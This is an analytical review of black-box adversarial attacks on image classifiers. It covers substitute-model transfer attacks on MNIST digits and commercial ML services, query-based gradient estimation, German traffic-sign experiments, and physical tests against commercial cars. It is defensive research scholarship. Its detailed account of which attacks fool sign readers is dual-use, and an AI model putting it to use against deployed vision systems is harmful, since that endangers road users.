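A classifier that guessed without using the image would be wrong on about 90% of MNIST digits, because the ten labels are roughly equally common. An untargeted transfer rate of 85% could therefore mean that the target model can no longer recognize the digits at all. At 96%, the target does worse than guessing, so the perturbations must push it away from the correct labels.

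### The MetaMind experiment

MetaMind ran an online service that trained deep networks on data its customers uploaded. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST training images and received a classifier 36 hours later. MetaMind reported that the classifier was 94.97% accurate on the 10% of the images that the service had kept out of training.

MetaMind's model was a weak classifier for MNIST. It made roughly five times as many mistakes as each of the four networks trained for *Black-box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (2019), which all got about 99% of the digits right. With only one target, it is hard to tell whether this weakness made the model easier to attack.

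Papernot and colleagues built two substitutes of the same design. Each had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by two ordinary layers of 200 units. The first started from 150 MNIST test digits and the second from the 100 trackpad digits. They trained both over six rounds of augmentation, with ten passes over the data in each round, and measured accuracy on the 9,850 test digits they had not used as seeds. The picture counts below follow from the doubling rule.

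| Round | Pictures, from test digits | Accuracy | Pictures, from trackpad digits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 24.86% | 100 | 18.70% |
| 2 | 600 | 65.38% | 400 | 29.79% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 80.36% | 1,600 | 40.64% |
| 5 | 4,800 | 79.18% | 3,200 | 56.95% |
| 6 | 9,600 | 81.20% | 6,400 | 67.00% |

The first substitute had nearly stopped improving by the fourth round. The second gained ten points in the sixth round alone, so a seventh might have narrowed the gap, though it would have required another 6,400 queries. The paper gives 6,400 as the size of the training set, but that figure matches only the set built from the trackpad seeds.

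The researchers then altered all 10,000 MNIST test digits with the fast gradient sign method. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the examples made with the first substitute and 78.72% of those made with the second. If its error rate on the unaltered digits was about 5%, the attacks succeeded on at least about 83% and 78% of the digits it otherwise classified correctly, so ordinary error explains very little of the result.

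The trackpad figure is more informative because those seeds did not come from MNIST. Starting from hand-drawn digits lowered the substitute's accuracy by 14 points but lowered the attack's transfer rate by less than six. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, adversarial examples from the trackpad substitute transferred slightly better than those from the MNIST-seeded one.

MetaMind's classifier favored certain wrong labels. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ it labeled 89% of the 3s as 8s, and as $\varepsilon$ grew it came to label most digits of every kind as 4 or 8. Papernot and colleagues suggest that networks may assign these two classes more easily. A classifier that labels every digit 4 or 8 is wrong on at least 80% of digits, because it can be right only on the real 4s and 8s. The 84.24% error rate is close to what this behavior alone would produce.

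The attack is much less useful to someone who wants to turn the 1 on a cheque into a 7 than to an attacker who will accept any error, and the experiment did not measure targeted transfer. It also had no random-noise baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the collapse in accuracy came from the direction of the perturbation and how much from the grey haze it added to the images.

### Amazon and Google

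Papernot and colleagues repeated the attack on classifiers they had trained on MNIST through Amazon's and Google's services. These were even less accurate, at 92.17% and 92%. The seeds were 100 MNIST test digits, and the substitutes were either deep networks or logistic regressions. The table gives the share of 10,000 adversarial examples at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ that each service misclassified.

| Queries | Amazon, deep substitute | Amazon, logistic substitute | Google, deep substitute | Google, logistic substitute |
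|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

The refinements in the last row are the alternating step size and the fixed-size random sample described earlier.

Amazon's classifier mislabeled 96.19% of the adversarial examples and Google's mislabeled 88.94%, in each case with a logistic regression substitute and 800 queries. Random guessing among ten digits would be wrong 90% of the time, so the perturbations must have pushed Amazon's classifier away from the correct digits. But Amazon's classifier was an unusually easy target. Papernot and colleagues eventually learned from Amazon's documentation that the service trained multinomial logistic regressions, the many-class version of the linear model in the four-pixel example.

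A logistic regression has one weight per pixel for each digit and no hidden layers. Two such models trained on the same task tend to learn similar weights, so their gradients have similar signs and a perturbation made for one tends to work on the other. Among five logistic regressions trained on separate sets of 10,000 digits, more than 94% of the adversarial examples crafted on any one model fooled any other at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The 96.19% rate against Amazon's model is only slightly higher. The substitute was also a logistic regression, like Amazon's model, and 800 queries were enough to train it.

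The crafting method also suits a linear target, though it is exact only with two classes. With ten classes, the gradient weights the nine other digits by their current probabilities, which change as the image changes.

The researchers never learned what kind of Google model they had attacked. They suspected it was shallow, because retraining it on adversarial examples did not protect it. Its accuracy was almost identical to that of Amazon's logistic regression, which fits that guess but doesn't prove it.

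The table also shows that extra queries helped the deep substitutes more. Going from 800 to 6,400 queries raised their transfer rate by 9 points against Amazon and 13 against Google, while the logistic substitute for Amazon had almost no room to improve. The effect of the refinements is less clear. Against Google, they brought the logistic substitute to 97.72% with fewer than a third of the queries, but the deep substitute's rate fell by more than five points. The table gives no measure of spread, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

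### How steeply transfer depends on ε

To save queries to MetaMind, Papernot and colleagues did most of their tuning on their own MNIST target, which had the same design as their main substitute. At a per-pixel change of $\varepsilon = 0.25$, only 22.35% of the examples transferred, even though a shared design should favour the attacker. The rate rose to 75.74% at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and 85.22% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so most of the increase came between 0.25 and 0.4.

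Linear interpolation between the first two measurements gives a misclassification rate of about 40% for the local target at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, less than half of MetaMind's 84.24%. The curve is probably not straight, but the two targets still seem to differ greatly. MetaMind's classifier already misclassified nine out of ten 3s at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. The 84.24% rate, the best-known figure in the paper, therefore comes from the more vulnerable of its two deep MNIST targets. The gap may be partly due to the weakness of MetaMind's model, and partly to the local target's substitutes being trained for five epochs per round instead of ten.

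In *PRADA*, Juuti and colleagues replicated the attack on ten target models, each trained on about 54,000 MNIST digits, with an average accuracy of 98%. The attacker started with 100 seed digits and doubled the set ten times, to 102,400 labelled pictures, 16 times as many as in the trackpad experiment. They let each pixel change by at most 64/255, a value they chose because it was in the middle of the range tested in the 2016 paper.

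It is unclear which pixel scale the 64/255 refers to. Papernot and colleagues used pixels from 0 to 1, whereas Juuti and colleagues rescaled theirs to between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide. If 64/255 were a distance on the wider scale, it would be only 0.125 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the two experiments would not be comparable.

The perturbation lengths show that the replication used $\varepsilon \approx 0.25$ in the terms of the 2016 paper, so 22.35% is the right figure to compare its results with. If each of the 784 pixels changes by at most 64/255, or 0.251, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of at most $28 \times 0.251 = 7.03$. Juuti and colleagues report average lengths between 8.5 and 10.3, which exceed that limit. Those lengths are possible if 64/255 is a fraction of the full range, because the limit on the wider scale is then 14.1.

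| Perturbation | Untargeted transfer | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 7.5% ± 2.7 | 1.0% ± 0.4 |
| One gradient step | 24.4% ± 5.9 | 8.3% ± 2.0 |
| Iterated steps | 57.4% ± 7.1 | 12.2% ± 2.3 |
| Iterated steps with momentum | 40.6% ± 8.4 | 17.0% ± 4.3 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations. Juuti and colleagues measured transfer on the 100 seed digits rather than on a separate test set, so the untargeted column covers only 100 digits per target. For the targeted column, they tried to turn each digit into each of the nine others.

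The 24.4% for one gradient step is close to the 22.35% from 2016, even though the targets and the number of queries were different. This is good evidence that a single step at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, computed on a substitute trained in the original way, fools an ordinary MNIST network about a quarter of the time. It also suggests that making many more queries barely raises that rate.

Random noise of the same size produced a 7.5% error rate on targets that normally make about 2% errors, so roughly a third of the single-step attack's error rate can be reached without a substitute model. The remaining 17 points come from the direction of the gradient. The noise had a slight advantage in this comparison because its average length was 10.3, against 9.2 for the attack.

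Taking 11 small steps more than doubled the untargeted success rate, though studies disagree about whether iterating helps transfer in general. Momentum worked best when the attacker wanted a particular digit, but only about one attempt in six succeeded. This substitute is therefore not much use for targeted attacks at $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

A substitute's agreement with its target on ordinary digits is a poor predictor of transfer. After the ten rounds, the substitutes agreed with their targets on about 95% of the MNIST test digits. Juuti and colleagues then changed how they trained the substitute and chose its queries, while keeping $\varepsilon$ and the total number of queries the same. Agreement rose only to 97.9%, but untargeted transfer with iterated steps rose from 56.2% to 87.7%, and targeted transfer from 10.6% to just over 39%. The original transfer rates were therefore low partly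 because of how the substitute was trained and its queries were chosen, and a defender should not take them as a limit on what an attacker can do at this $\varepsilon$.

### Whether the digits stay readable

Papernot and colleagues say the perturbation in the MetaMind experiment does not affect human recognition. They ran no reading test at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, but arithmetic supports the claim. A fully black background pixel can rise to at most 0.3, and a fully white stroke pixel can fall to no less than 0.7, so the white pixels remain at least 0.4 brighter than the black ones. Setting all pixels below 0.5 to black and the rest to white would recover these pixels exactly. Only the grey pixels along the edges of the strokes could end up on the wrong side of that threshold.

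In general, the remaining contrast is at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$:

| ε | Contrast left, at worst | Transfer to the local target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 22.35% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | no figure given |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 75.74% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 85.22% |

At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which is why Bhagoji and colleagues stopped at 0.4. The fast gradient sign method doesn't aim for a grey square, but a budget that can erase the digit is too large for an experiment on adversarial examples, so the 85.22% should carry little weight. Papernot and colleagues themselves advise against going above 0.4, because transfer barely improves while the changes become easier to see.

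The curve is thus steep where the digits lose contrast but people can probably still read them. This makes $\varepsilon = 0.3$ defensible for MNIST if the digits only need to stay readable.

### Estimating the target's gradient with queries

An attacker who gets probabilities back from the target can do without a substitute. Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, estimate the target's input gradient by nudging one pixel at a time. Let $g(x)$ be the gap between the raw scores of the runner-up digit and the correct one. The attacker can compute this gap from the logarithms of the two probabilities, because the unknown constant in the logarithms cancels out. For each pixel $i$, the attacker then queries the target twice and takes

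$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{g(x + h e_i) - g(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ stands for a change to pixel $i$ alone and $h$ is a small number. A full gradient for an MNIST digit takes $2 \times 784 = 1{,}568$ queries. The attacker feeds the estimate into the fast gradient sign method, or into its iterated version, as if it were the true gradient.

The attacker can reduce the number of queries to 196 by slightly changing eight randomly chosen pixels together and using the average result for all eight. The results below are for untargeted attacks at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, on a 0-to-1 scale, against a network with 99.2% accuracy.

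| Attack | Queries per digit | Target misclassifies | Average Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, pixel by pixel | 1,568 | 92.9% | 6.1 |
| One step, groups of eight | 196 | 61.5% | 6.0 |
| 40 steps, pixel by pixel | 62,720 | 100% | 2.1 |
| 40 steps, groups of eight | 8,000 | 98.4% | 1.9 |

One-step attacks using the estimated gradient did about as well as those using the true gradient, and clearly better than examples transferred from another network. With 40 steps, the attack fooled the target every time, and its perturbations were about a third as long. The advantage was even greater for targeted attacks. One step produced the chosen digit only about 30% of the time, but 40 steps with the full estimate did so over 99% of the time. The best targeted rate in the replication of the original substitute recipe was 17.0%, at the slightly smaller $\varepsilon$.

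These results do not directly test the 2016 attack, because the transferred examples came from a second network that was not trained to imitate the target. Bhagoji and colleagues had trained this network on MNIST without querying the target, and it was much more accurate than the substitutes for MetaMind.

*ZOO* (2017) describes another attack based on estimated gradients and claims that it significantly outperforms the substitute method, as implemented in the CleverHans library. But the attack combines estimated gradients with Carlini and Wagner's powerful search, and the paper attributes part of its advantage to that search. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the gradient's source from the effect of the search. The attack also needs about 1.5 million queries per MNIST digit, according to Bhagoji and colleagues.

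The substitute is still the better choice when the target returns only labels, and even rounding the probabilities makes gradients much harder to estimate. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded them to two decimal places, none of their attacks succeeded more than 28% of the time with the same settings. Attackers can use labels alone without a substitute by starting from a picture that the target already misclassifies and following the decision boundary towards the original, but Bhagoji and colleagues report that this takes up to 1.2 million queries for one adversarial example.

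A substitute also requires fewer queries when the attacker wants to alter many pictures. Training one substitute took 6,400 queries, fewer than estimating one full gradient for each of five or more digits. For the 10,000 digits in the MetaMind experiment, the estimates would have taken 15.7 million queries. Estimating in groups of eight would still have taken nearly two million.

Estimating a gradient also takes more queries for larger pictures. According to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), an attacker who goes pixel by pixel needs 536,406 queries to estimate a single gradient for a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels. Other methods need fewer queries, but the attacker still has to query the target again for every new picture. That may be impossible if the service limits queries or the attacker gets only one attempt.

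An attacker who has a substitute and can query the target for probabilities can use the substitute's gradient as a first guess at the target's gradient, then correct it with queries. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) develops this idea to reduce the number of queries on large images.

### What MNIST can show

Researchers use MNIST mainly because it is convenient, with small images, only ten classes and strong contrast. Bhagoji and colleagues call it a "sanity-check" benchmark. It is only a first test of an attack, though an attack that fails it seems unlikely to be practical elsewhere.

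*ZOO*, which promotes a rival method, objects that the substitute attack had succeeded only against small MNIST networks and would hardly scale to ImageNet, a huge collection of photographs. The first claim overlooks the 2016 results on traffic signs, but the second identifies a real difficulty. A hundred seed images cover most of the ways to write ten digits, but very little of what a general photograph classifier has to recognize.

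*Black-box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* tested a range of query attacks on both MNIST and ImageNet. Two of them, including one that uses gradients from other networks to guide its queries, were efficient on ImageNet but did very badly on MNIST. A method's rank on handwritten digits can therefore be higher or lower than its rank on photographs.

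## Results on German traffic signs

Traffic signs are a harder test than digits because they are photographed on the road, in all kinds of light and from many distances. They also matter more. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* that a car can read signs only with its cameras, so its other sensors cannot correct a mistake.

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), published in 2011, has more than 50,000 colour photographs of 43 kinds of sign. Each photograph shows a single sign, so a classifier doesn't have to locate it in a street scene. The photographs range from 15 to over 200 pixels across, so experimenters resize them all, usually to 32 by 32. At that size, with red, green and blue values for each pixel, the classifier receives 3,072 numbers, compared with 784 for a digit image.

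### The 2016 experiment

Papernot and colleagues trained the target on their own machine, using 35,000 of the photographs. They then built three substitutes in the same way as for the digits, with six rounds of augmentation and steps of 0.1. They took the seeds from the benchmark's test set and used more than for the digits because each picture has more components.

| Substitute | Hidden layers | Seeds | Pictures after six rounds | Accuracy |
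|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | two convolutional, two ordinary | 1,000 | 64,000 | 71.42% |
| D | same as C | 500 | 32,000 | 60.12% |
| E | two convolutional, three ordinary | 1,000 | 64,000 | 71.42% |

The picture counts follow from the doubling rule, and they weaken the case that the attack takes little effort. Substitutes C and E needed 64,000 labels from a target that was trained on 35,000 labeled pictures. The attacker still avoids most of the work of collecting photographs, since only 1,000 of the 64,000 pictures are real.

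The researchers altered photographs from the test set with the fast gradient sign method. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, each substitute misclassified at least 98.98% of the images made for it, and the target misclassified between 64.24% and 69.03%, compared with 84.24% for MetaMind on digits. The target still classified roughly a third of the altered signs correctly, while random guessing among 43 signs would be right about 2% of the time, so the attack had not simply made the images unreadable to it.

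Papernot and colleagues do not report the target's accuracy on unaltered signs or its error rate under random noise. The missing accuracy figure probably matters little. If the target normally classified 95% of signs correctly, as similar networks did in a later replication, the attack still caused errors on at least 62% of the signs the target would otherwise have classified correctly. The missing noise test is more serious, as it was in the MetaMind experiment.

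Substitutes C and D have the same layers and differ only in their seed images and the images generated from them. D had half as many images as C and was 11 points less accurate, but its adversarial examples transferred at least as well as those from C and E. D would therefore have been enough for an attacker with a limited budget.

### What ε means on a standardised photograph

Below $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the altered signs transferred better than altered digits at the same $\varepsilon$. Papernot and colleagues think this is likely because the sign images have more components, which means "almost 4 times more perturbation" for the same $\varepsilon$.

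The factor of four is right only if size is measured by the sum of the changes. If each of the $n$ components changes by $\varepsilon$, the sum is $n\varepsilon$, and $3{,}072/784$ is about 3.9. The Euclidean length is $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, which is only about twice as large for $n = 3{,}072$ as for $n = 784$.

Adding input components strengthens an attack only if they increase the model's total weight. Suppose someone enlarges a picture by replacing each pixel with four copies. A linear model can give the enlarged picture the same score by putting a quarter of the old weight on each copy. The perturbation then acts on four times as many pixels, each with a quarter of the effect, so the score shifts by the same amount as before.

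A more basic problem is that $\varepsilon$ has different units in the two experiments. The digits had pixel values from 0 to 1, but for the signs, the researchers subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation. If they applied the perturbation after this rescaling, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ means three tenths of a standard deviation. Values between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the change would be at most 0.15 on the digits' scale. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a plausible value for photographs, it would be 0.075, or about 19 of the 255 steps between black and white.

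The table compares the sizes on the 0-to-1 scale (arithmetic, ignoring clipping).

| Experiment at ε = 0.3 | Change per component | Euclidean length | Summed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 8.4 | 235 |
| Signs, if ε were on the 0-to-1 scale | 0.3 | 16.6 | 922 |
| Signs, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.15 | 8.3 | 461 |
| Signs, standard deviation 0.25 | 0.075 | 4.2 | 230 |

In the last row, the summed change is almost the same as for the digits, and the Euclidean length is half as large. The signs may therefore have transferred better without more total perturbation, and if so, the explanation fails. Another possible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that many signs look alike. Two speed limit signs can differ by a single numeral, which covers only a few pixels in a 32-by-32 image, so a small change may be enough to turn one into the other.

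Papernot and colleagues describe the perturbation at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ as hard for people to distinguish. The smaller units make this claim much more believable, because the change is 0.075 rather than 0.3. Papernot and colleagues did not test whether people could still read the perturbed signs.

### Thirty photographs of one sign

The benchmark contains up to 30 photographs of each physical sign, taken from different distances and angles. Splitting the photographs at random puts pictures of the same sign in both the training and test sets. A model can then do well on the test set partly because it was trained on other pictures of those signs, with the same scratches and background.

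Juuti and colleagues, who replicated the attack on signs as well as digits, note that the 2016 experiment did not keep the physical signs in its seeds separate from those in the photographs it attacked. Both came from the test set, which has 12,630 photographs, or 421 signs if each sign appears 30 times. If the photographs are in random order, the 1,000 seeds for C and E would be expected to include at least one picture of about 92% of those signs, and the 500 seeds for D about 70%. Most of the attacked photographs would then show a sign that the substitute had been trained on.

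This overlap probably raised the substitutes' accuracy but may not have raised the transfer rate, because D would have been trained on fewer of the signs and its examples transferred just as well.

Juuti and colleagues divided the benchmark by physical sign. They trained the target on 36,629 photographs, gave the attacker a pool of 2,580 and kept the 12,630 test photographs for measuring agreement. The target was 95% accurate. Untargeted transfer was even higher than in 2016:

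| What the attacker used | Untargeted transfer |
|---|---|
| 5 real photographs of each kind of sign | 91% |
| 50 real photographs of each kind | 98% |
| 10 real photographs of each kind, plus about 110,000 synthetic queries | 98.4% to 100% |

The result in the first row is remarkable because the attack used only 215 queries (five photographs of each kind of sign) and no synthetic images. But this attack was easier than the one in 2016 because the attacker knew the target's architecture, took several gradient steps instead of one, and used a larger perturbation. If the limit was the same as for their digits, about 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, the perturbation was at least 1.7 times the size of the 2016 perturbation at $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

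As with the digits, the attacker altered the same seed pictures it had used to train the substitute, so the substitute's gradients may have been unusually accurate on them. Real attackers can also attack pictures they have already used, but the result does not show how well the method works on a sign the substitute has never seen. Dividing the photographs by sign only removed the overlap between the attacker's pictures and the target's.

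Repeated photographs of the same sign also limit what an attacker can learn from more seeds. Targeted transfer stopped improving after 20 to 30 real photographs of each kind of sign, which Juuti and colleagues attribute to the similarity between the photographs. The attacker's pool averaged 60 photographs for each of the 43 kinds, which fits that explanation. If the pool was evenly divided, it held only two physical signs of each kind, so beyond a certain point the additional seeds were mostly further views of those two signs.

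### A better copy that attacks worse

Targeted transfer rates were more useful for comparing substitutes than untargeted rates, which were all nearly 100%. Juuti and colleagues tried to make the target model classify each photograph as each of nine chosen wrong signs. A model that picked wrong labels at random would return the chosen one only 2.4% of the time.

They compared three ways of training a substitute, each starting from ten real photographs of each kind of sign. The first was the 2016 method. The second was their own, which tuned the training settings and created each new query by taking several small steps towards a randomly chosen wrong label. The third also tuned the settings but made new queries without using the substitute's gradient, by shifting each of a picture's red, green and blue channels by its own random amount.

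| Method | Agreement, seeds only | Targeted transfer, seeds only | Agreement, 110,880 queries | Targeted transfer, 110,880 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 method | 4.8% | 2.4% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| New method | 32.0% | 16.9% | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| Colour-based queries | 32.0% | 16.9% | 62.5% | 27.5% |

Some kinds of sign are much more common in the benchmark than others, so Juuti and colleagues measured agreement with a score that gives each of the 43 kinds equal weight (the macro-averaged F-score). A substitute that copies the target well on common signs but badly on rare ones gets a low score. The agreement figures are therefore lower than simple percentages of matching labels would be, so the 16.9% is not comparable with the accuracies of 60% to 71% from 2016.

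The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because both methods start from equally good substitutes. Colour-based queries raised agreement by 30.5 points and targeted transfer by 10.6, while gradient-based queries raised them by 15.6 and 67.9 points. The substitute trained with colour-based queries therefore agreed with the target more often on ordinary photographs, but its targeted adversarial examples transferred far less often.

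Juuti and colleagues suggest that changing colours helps agreement because the contrast of the photographs varies so much. A photograph with shifted colours resembles the same sign in different light, and the test set contains such differences in lighting. But these queries move each picture in only three directions out of 3,072. They give the attacker almost no information about what happens when one small patch gets brighter and its neighbour gets darker, which is the kind of change that makes up a perturbation.

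Even with the 2016 method, adversarial examples transferred from a substitute that barely agreed with the target by the agreement score. They made the target predict the chosen wrong sign 41.1% of the time, about 17 times the rate of random guessing. With 50 real pictures per class and no synthetic ones, agreement was higher on digits than on signs (93% versus 47%), but untargeted transfer was lower (48% versus 98%).

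A separate comparison in the same paper helps to explain the new method's advantage. When Juuti and colleagues tuned only the training and kept the original kind of query, targeted transfer was 59.3%. Changing the queries as well raised it to 76.3%, and the final version, with larger steps, reached 84.8%. So better training and better queries contributed about equally. Colour-based queries reached only 9.5% in this comparison, well below the 27.5% in the table, and Juuti and colleagues do not explain the difference. On either figure, colour-based queries did much worse than gradient-based ones.

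### From an image file to a printed sign

In all of these experiments, the researchers changed pixel values in image files. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* opens with a stop sign that a network labels as a yield sign after such a change. Papernot and colleagues thought stickers or paint could conceivably have the same effect on a real sign, but did not test this. Pavlitska and colleagues mark the 2016 attack as "real-world" in their overview, although its traffic-sign experiment was entirely digital.

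An attacker who can only alter the sign has much less control. On a sign 60 centimetres wide, one pixel of a 32-by-32 image covers almost two centimetres, and which part of the sign falls on which pixel changes as the car moves. The alteration has to work after printing, in changing light and through the car's camera. A real system also has to detect the sign in the street scene before classifying it, and it has many chances to do so as the car approaches.

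Pavlitska and colleagues trace attacks on physical signs back to 2017, when Eykholt and colleagues fooled sign classifiers with black and white stickers. Lu and colleagues soon objected that the stickers did not fool detectors, which locate objects in a whole scene. They later fooled a detector themselves, but only with large, obvious changes to the sign. By 2023 Pavlitska and colleagues still saw a large gap between what works digitally and what works in the real world. Only a few studies had tested their attacks from a moving car.

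More recent experiments give an idea of how much less effective the attacks are in photographs than in digital files. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) attacked four sign classifiers trained on TSRD, a different collection of sign photographs, by altering only a narrow band around the edge of each sign. In digital form, up to 74.0% of the examples that fooled one classifier also fooled another, but transfer depended heavily on the pair of models. Examples made on GTSRB-CNN, a network originally designed for the German signs, transferred best, while those made on the other three classifiers did poorly against it.

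Ji and colleagues printed those best examples on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone. The photographs fooled GTSRB-CNN itself 78.3% of the time and the other three classifiers between 43.3% and 51.7% of the time. All four classifiers labeled the unaltered prints correctly, so blurred or badly lit photographs do not explain the errors.

These figures come from conditions that favoured the attacker. The four classifiers had been trained on the same photographs, and the researchers printed only examples that had already worked digitally. They photographed the printouts from within 1.5 metres and cropped each photograph before classification. An A4 sheet is about a third as wide as a 60-centimetre sign, so 1.5 metres corresponds to viewing a real sign from about four metres away. Even over that short range, the success rate fell with distance.

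Transfer between detectors can be far weaker. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an older attack in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. The attack adjusts individual pixels to make a detector report a stop sign where there is none. In simulated scenes, it fooled the detector it was made for 98.6% of the time. Against seven other detectors, it succeeded between 0.5% and 20.4% of the time, averaging about 5% (calculated from the reported rates). Ma and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they used images supplied by the older attack's designers, and the 98.6% success rate shows that those images worked as intended.

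### Tests on commercial cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. They reported that their altered signs consistently fooled a car's sign reader in real driving. Later studies described two more successful attacks, but each covered a single vehicle model.

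In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test on four vehicle models from leading brands in the United States. They tried to make each car miss a real stop sign or 25 mph speed-limit sign, using published attacks computed on publicly available surrogate models. The original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%. In this test, the attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate. The overall success rate was 6.67%, which is what two complete successes in 30 would give.

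Wang and colleagues first repeated the three attacks on the academic models and matched or exceeded most of the published success rates. One fell slightly short, at 60.5% instead of 63.5%. Poor reproduction of the attacks therefore does not explain their failures on the cars. One attack worked every time against one function of a commercial system, although its original paper had reported a transfer rate below 20%. Transfer rates between academic models were thus a poor guide to results on cars and could be too high or too low.

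Wang and colleagues think one major reason for the failures is how commercial systems remember signs. Once a car detects a sign, it keeps the sign's type and position in memory until it has passed the sign. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while an attack that makes a false sign appear only has to succeed once.

A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that the car has $n$ separate chances to read the sign and that the attack succeeds at each one with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then

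$$P(\text{hide}) = p^n, \qquad P(\text{appear}) = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and five chances, hiding works 3.1% of the time and a false sign appears 96.9% of the time. For the same $p$, hiding is never easier than making a false sign appear, because $p^n \le p \le 1-(1-p)^n$. Real chances are not independent, since consecutive video frames look much alike, so the true gap may be smaller. But when Wang and colleagues reassessed earlier hiding attacks and accounted for memory, some with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even with full access to the model.

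Memory may not fully explain the 28 failures. The same failures would occur if an attack did not transfer to a car's detector, and the results for the pixel-based attack show that this can happen. Wang and colleagues could not inspect the cars' software, so they could not tell the two causes apart.

Ma and colleagues later reported a 97% success rate on commercial vehicles. This is not directly comparable with the 6.67% because they made false signs appear, which a car's memory makes easier. They also used an image generator instead of adjusting individual pixels, and in simulation their images transferred much better between detectors. They tested only two vehicles and two kinds of false sign, with ten drives for each scenario, all on a sunny afternoon.

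They also surveyed 121 people to check whether anyone would take the images for real signs, which would disqualify them as adversarial examples. 21% of the respondents did. Only 41% thought the images were likely to appear in daily life, so most people might notice something odd about them.

Both of these studies computed their attacks on public models and relied on transfer alone, without training a substitute on a car's outputs. The 2016 method would require an attacker to show a car tens of thousands of pictures and record its response to each, which is much slower than sending them to a web service. The high transfer rates on the German benchmark therefore apply most directly to a sign classifier that accepts image files and returns labels.

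## Why a perturbation computed on one model fools another

The target has different weights from the substitute, often different layers and sometimes no gradient at all. An explanation of why adversarial examples transfer anyway needs four premises:

1. Models trained on the same task learn similar functions near the data.
2. Models that compute similar functions have similar input gradients.
3. The target's loss is nearly linear over the change that the attacker makes.
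4. The perturbation is larger than the gap between the two models' decision boundaries.

If the two models' gradients are similar, the substitute's gradient points in roughly the direction that increases the target's loss. If the target's loss is also nearly linear, moving in that direction keeps increasing it for the whole length of the perturbation. If the gap between the models' decision boundaries is small, an image pushed well past the substitute's boundary is usually past the target's as well.

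### Same labels, different gradients

Two classifiers that each classify 98% of test digits correctly must agree on at least 96% of them, because they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. In that sense, models trained for the same task learn similar functions, at least on unaltered digits.

The step from similar functions to similar gradients is the weakest in the argument. Adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10. Trained networks are smoother than that, but nothing guarantees that two networks giving the same labels have similar gradients. The traffic-sign replication came close to showing this, since colour-based queries led to better agreement than gradient-based ones but much worse targeted transfer.

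Two image classifiers can also reach the same label by relying on different parts of a picture. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) compares attention maps, which highlight the regions that matter most to a network's output. For one photograph of a snake, the map highlights the belly for ResNet-18, a convolutional network, but the head and tail for Swin, a different type of network. A perturbation concentrated on the belly may therefore have little effect on Swin. These maps are illustrations and don't measure how often such differences occur.

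Closely related models seem to have more similar gradients. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds that ordinary networks tend to rely on small regions of the image, which makes a perturbation specific to the network it came from. But it also reports strong transfer within families of networks, for example from DenseNet121 to the larger DenseNet201, and attributes this to the very similar features these networks learn.

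### The 2016 test of gradient signs

Papernot and colleagues tested directly whether substitutes and targets have related gradients. Two models whose derivatives have the same signs produce the same fast gradient sign perturbation. The researchers reasoned that if the signs were independent, the perturbations would be too, and examples should not transfer.

For each pixel $i$, let $p_i$ be the share of digits on which the substitute's derivative is positive, $q_i$ the same share for the target, and $r_i$ the share on which both are positive. Independence would make $r_i$ equal to $p_i q_i$. The researchers added up the departures from that value over all pixels, with $N$ as the number of digits:

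$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(r_i N - p_i q_i N)^2}{p_i q_i N}.$$

The substitutes scored between 61,403 and 88,813, compared with 596 for two matrices of random signs, so independence can be ruled out. The exact p-values are less reliable because the test treats neighbouring pixels as independent.

These large scores correspond to modest agreement between the two models. If the test used 10,000 digits and positive and negative signs were equally common, a score of 61,403 means that the models' signs matched at most about 59% of the time on average, and 88,813 means at most about 61%, compared with 50% by chance. The scores are large because the departures from chance add up over 784 pixels and thousands of digits.

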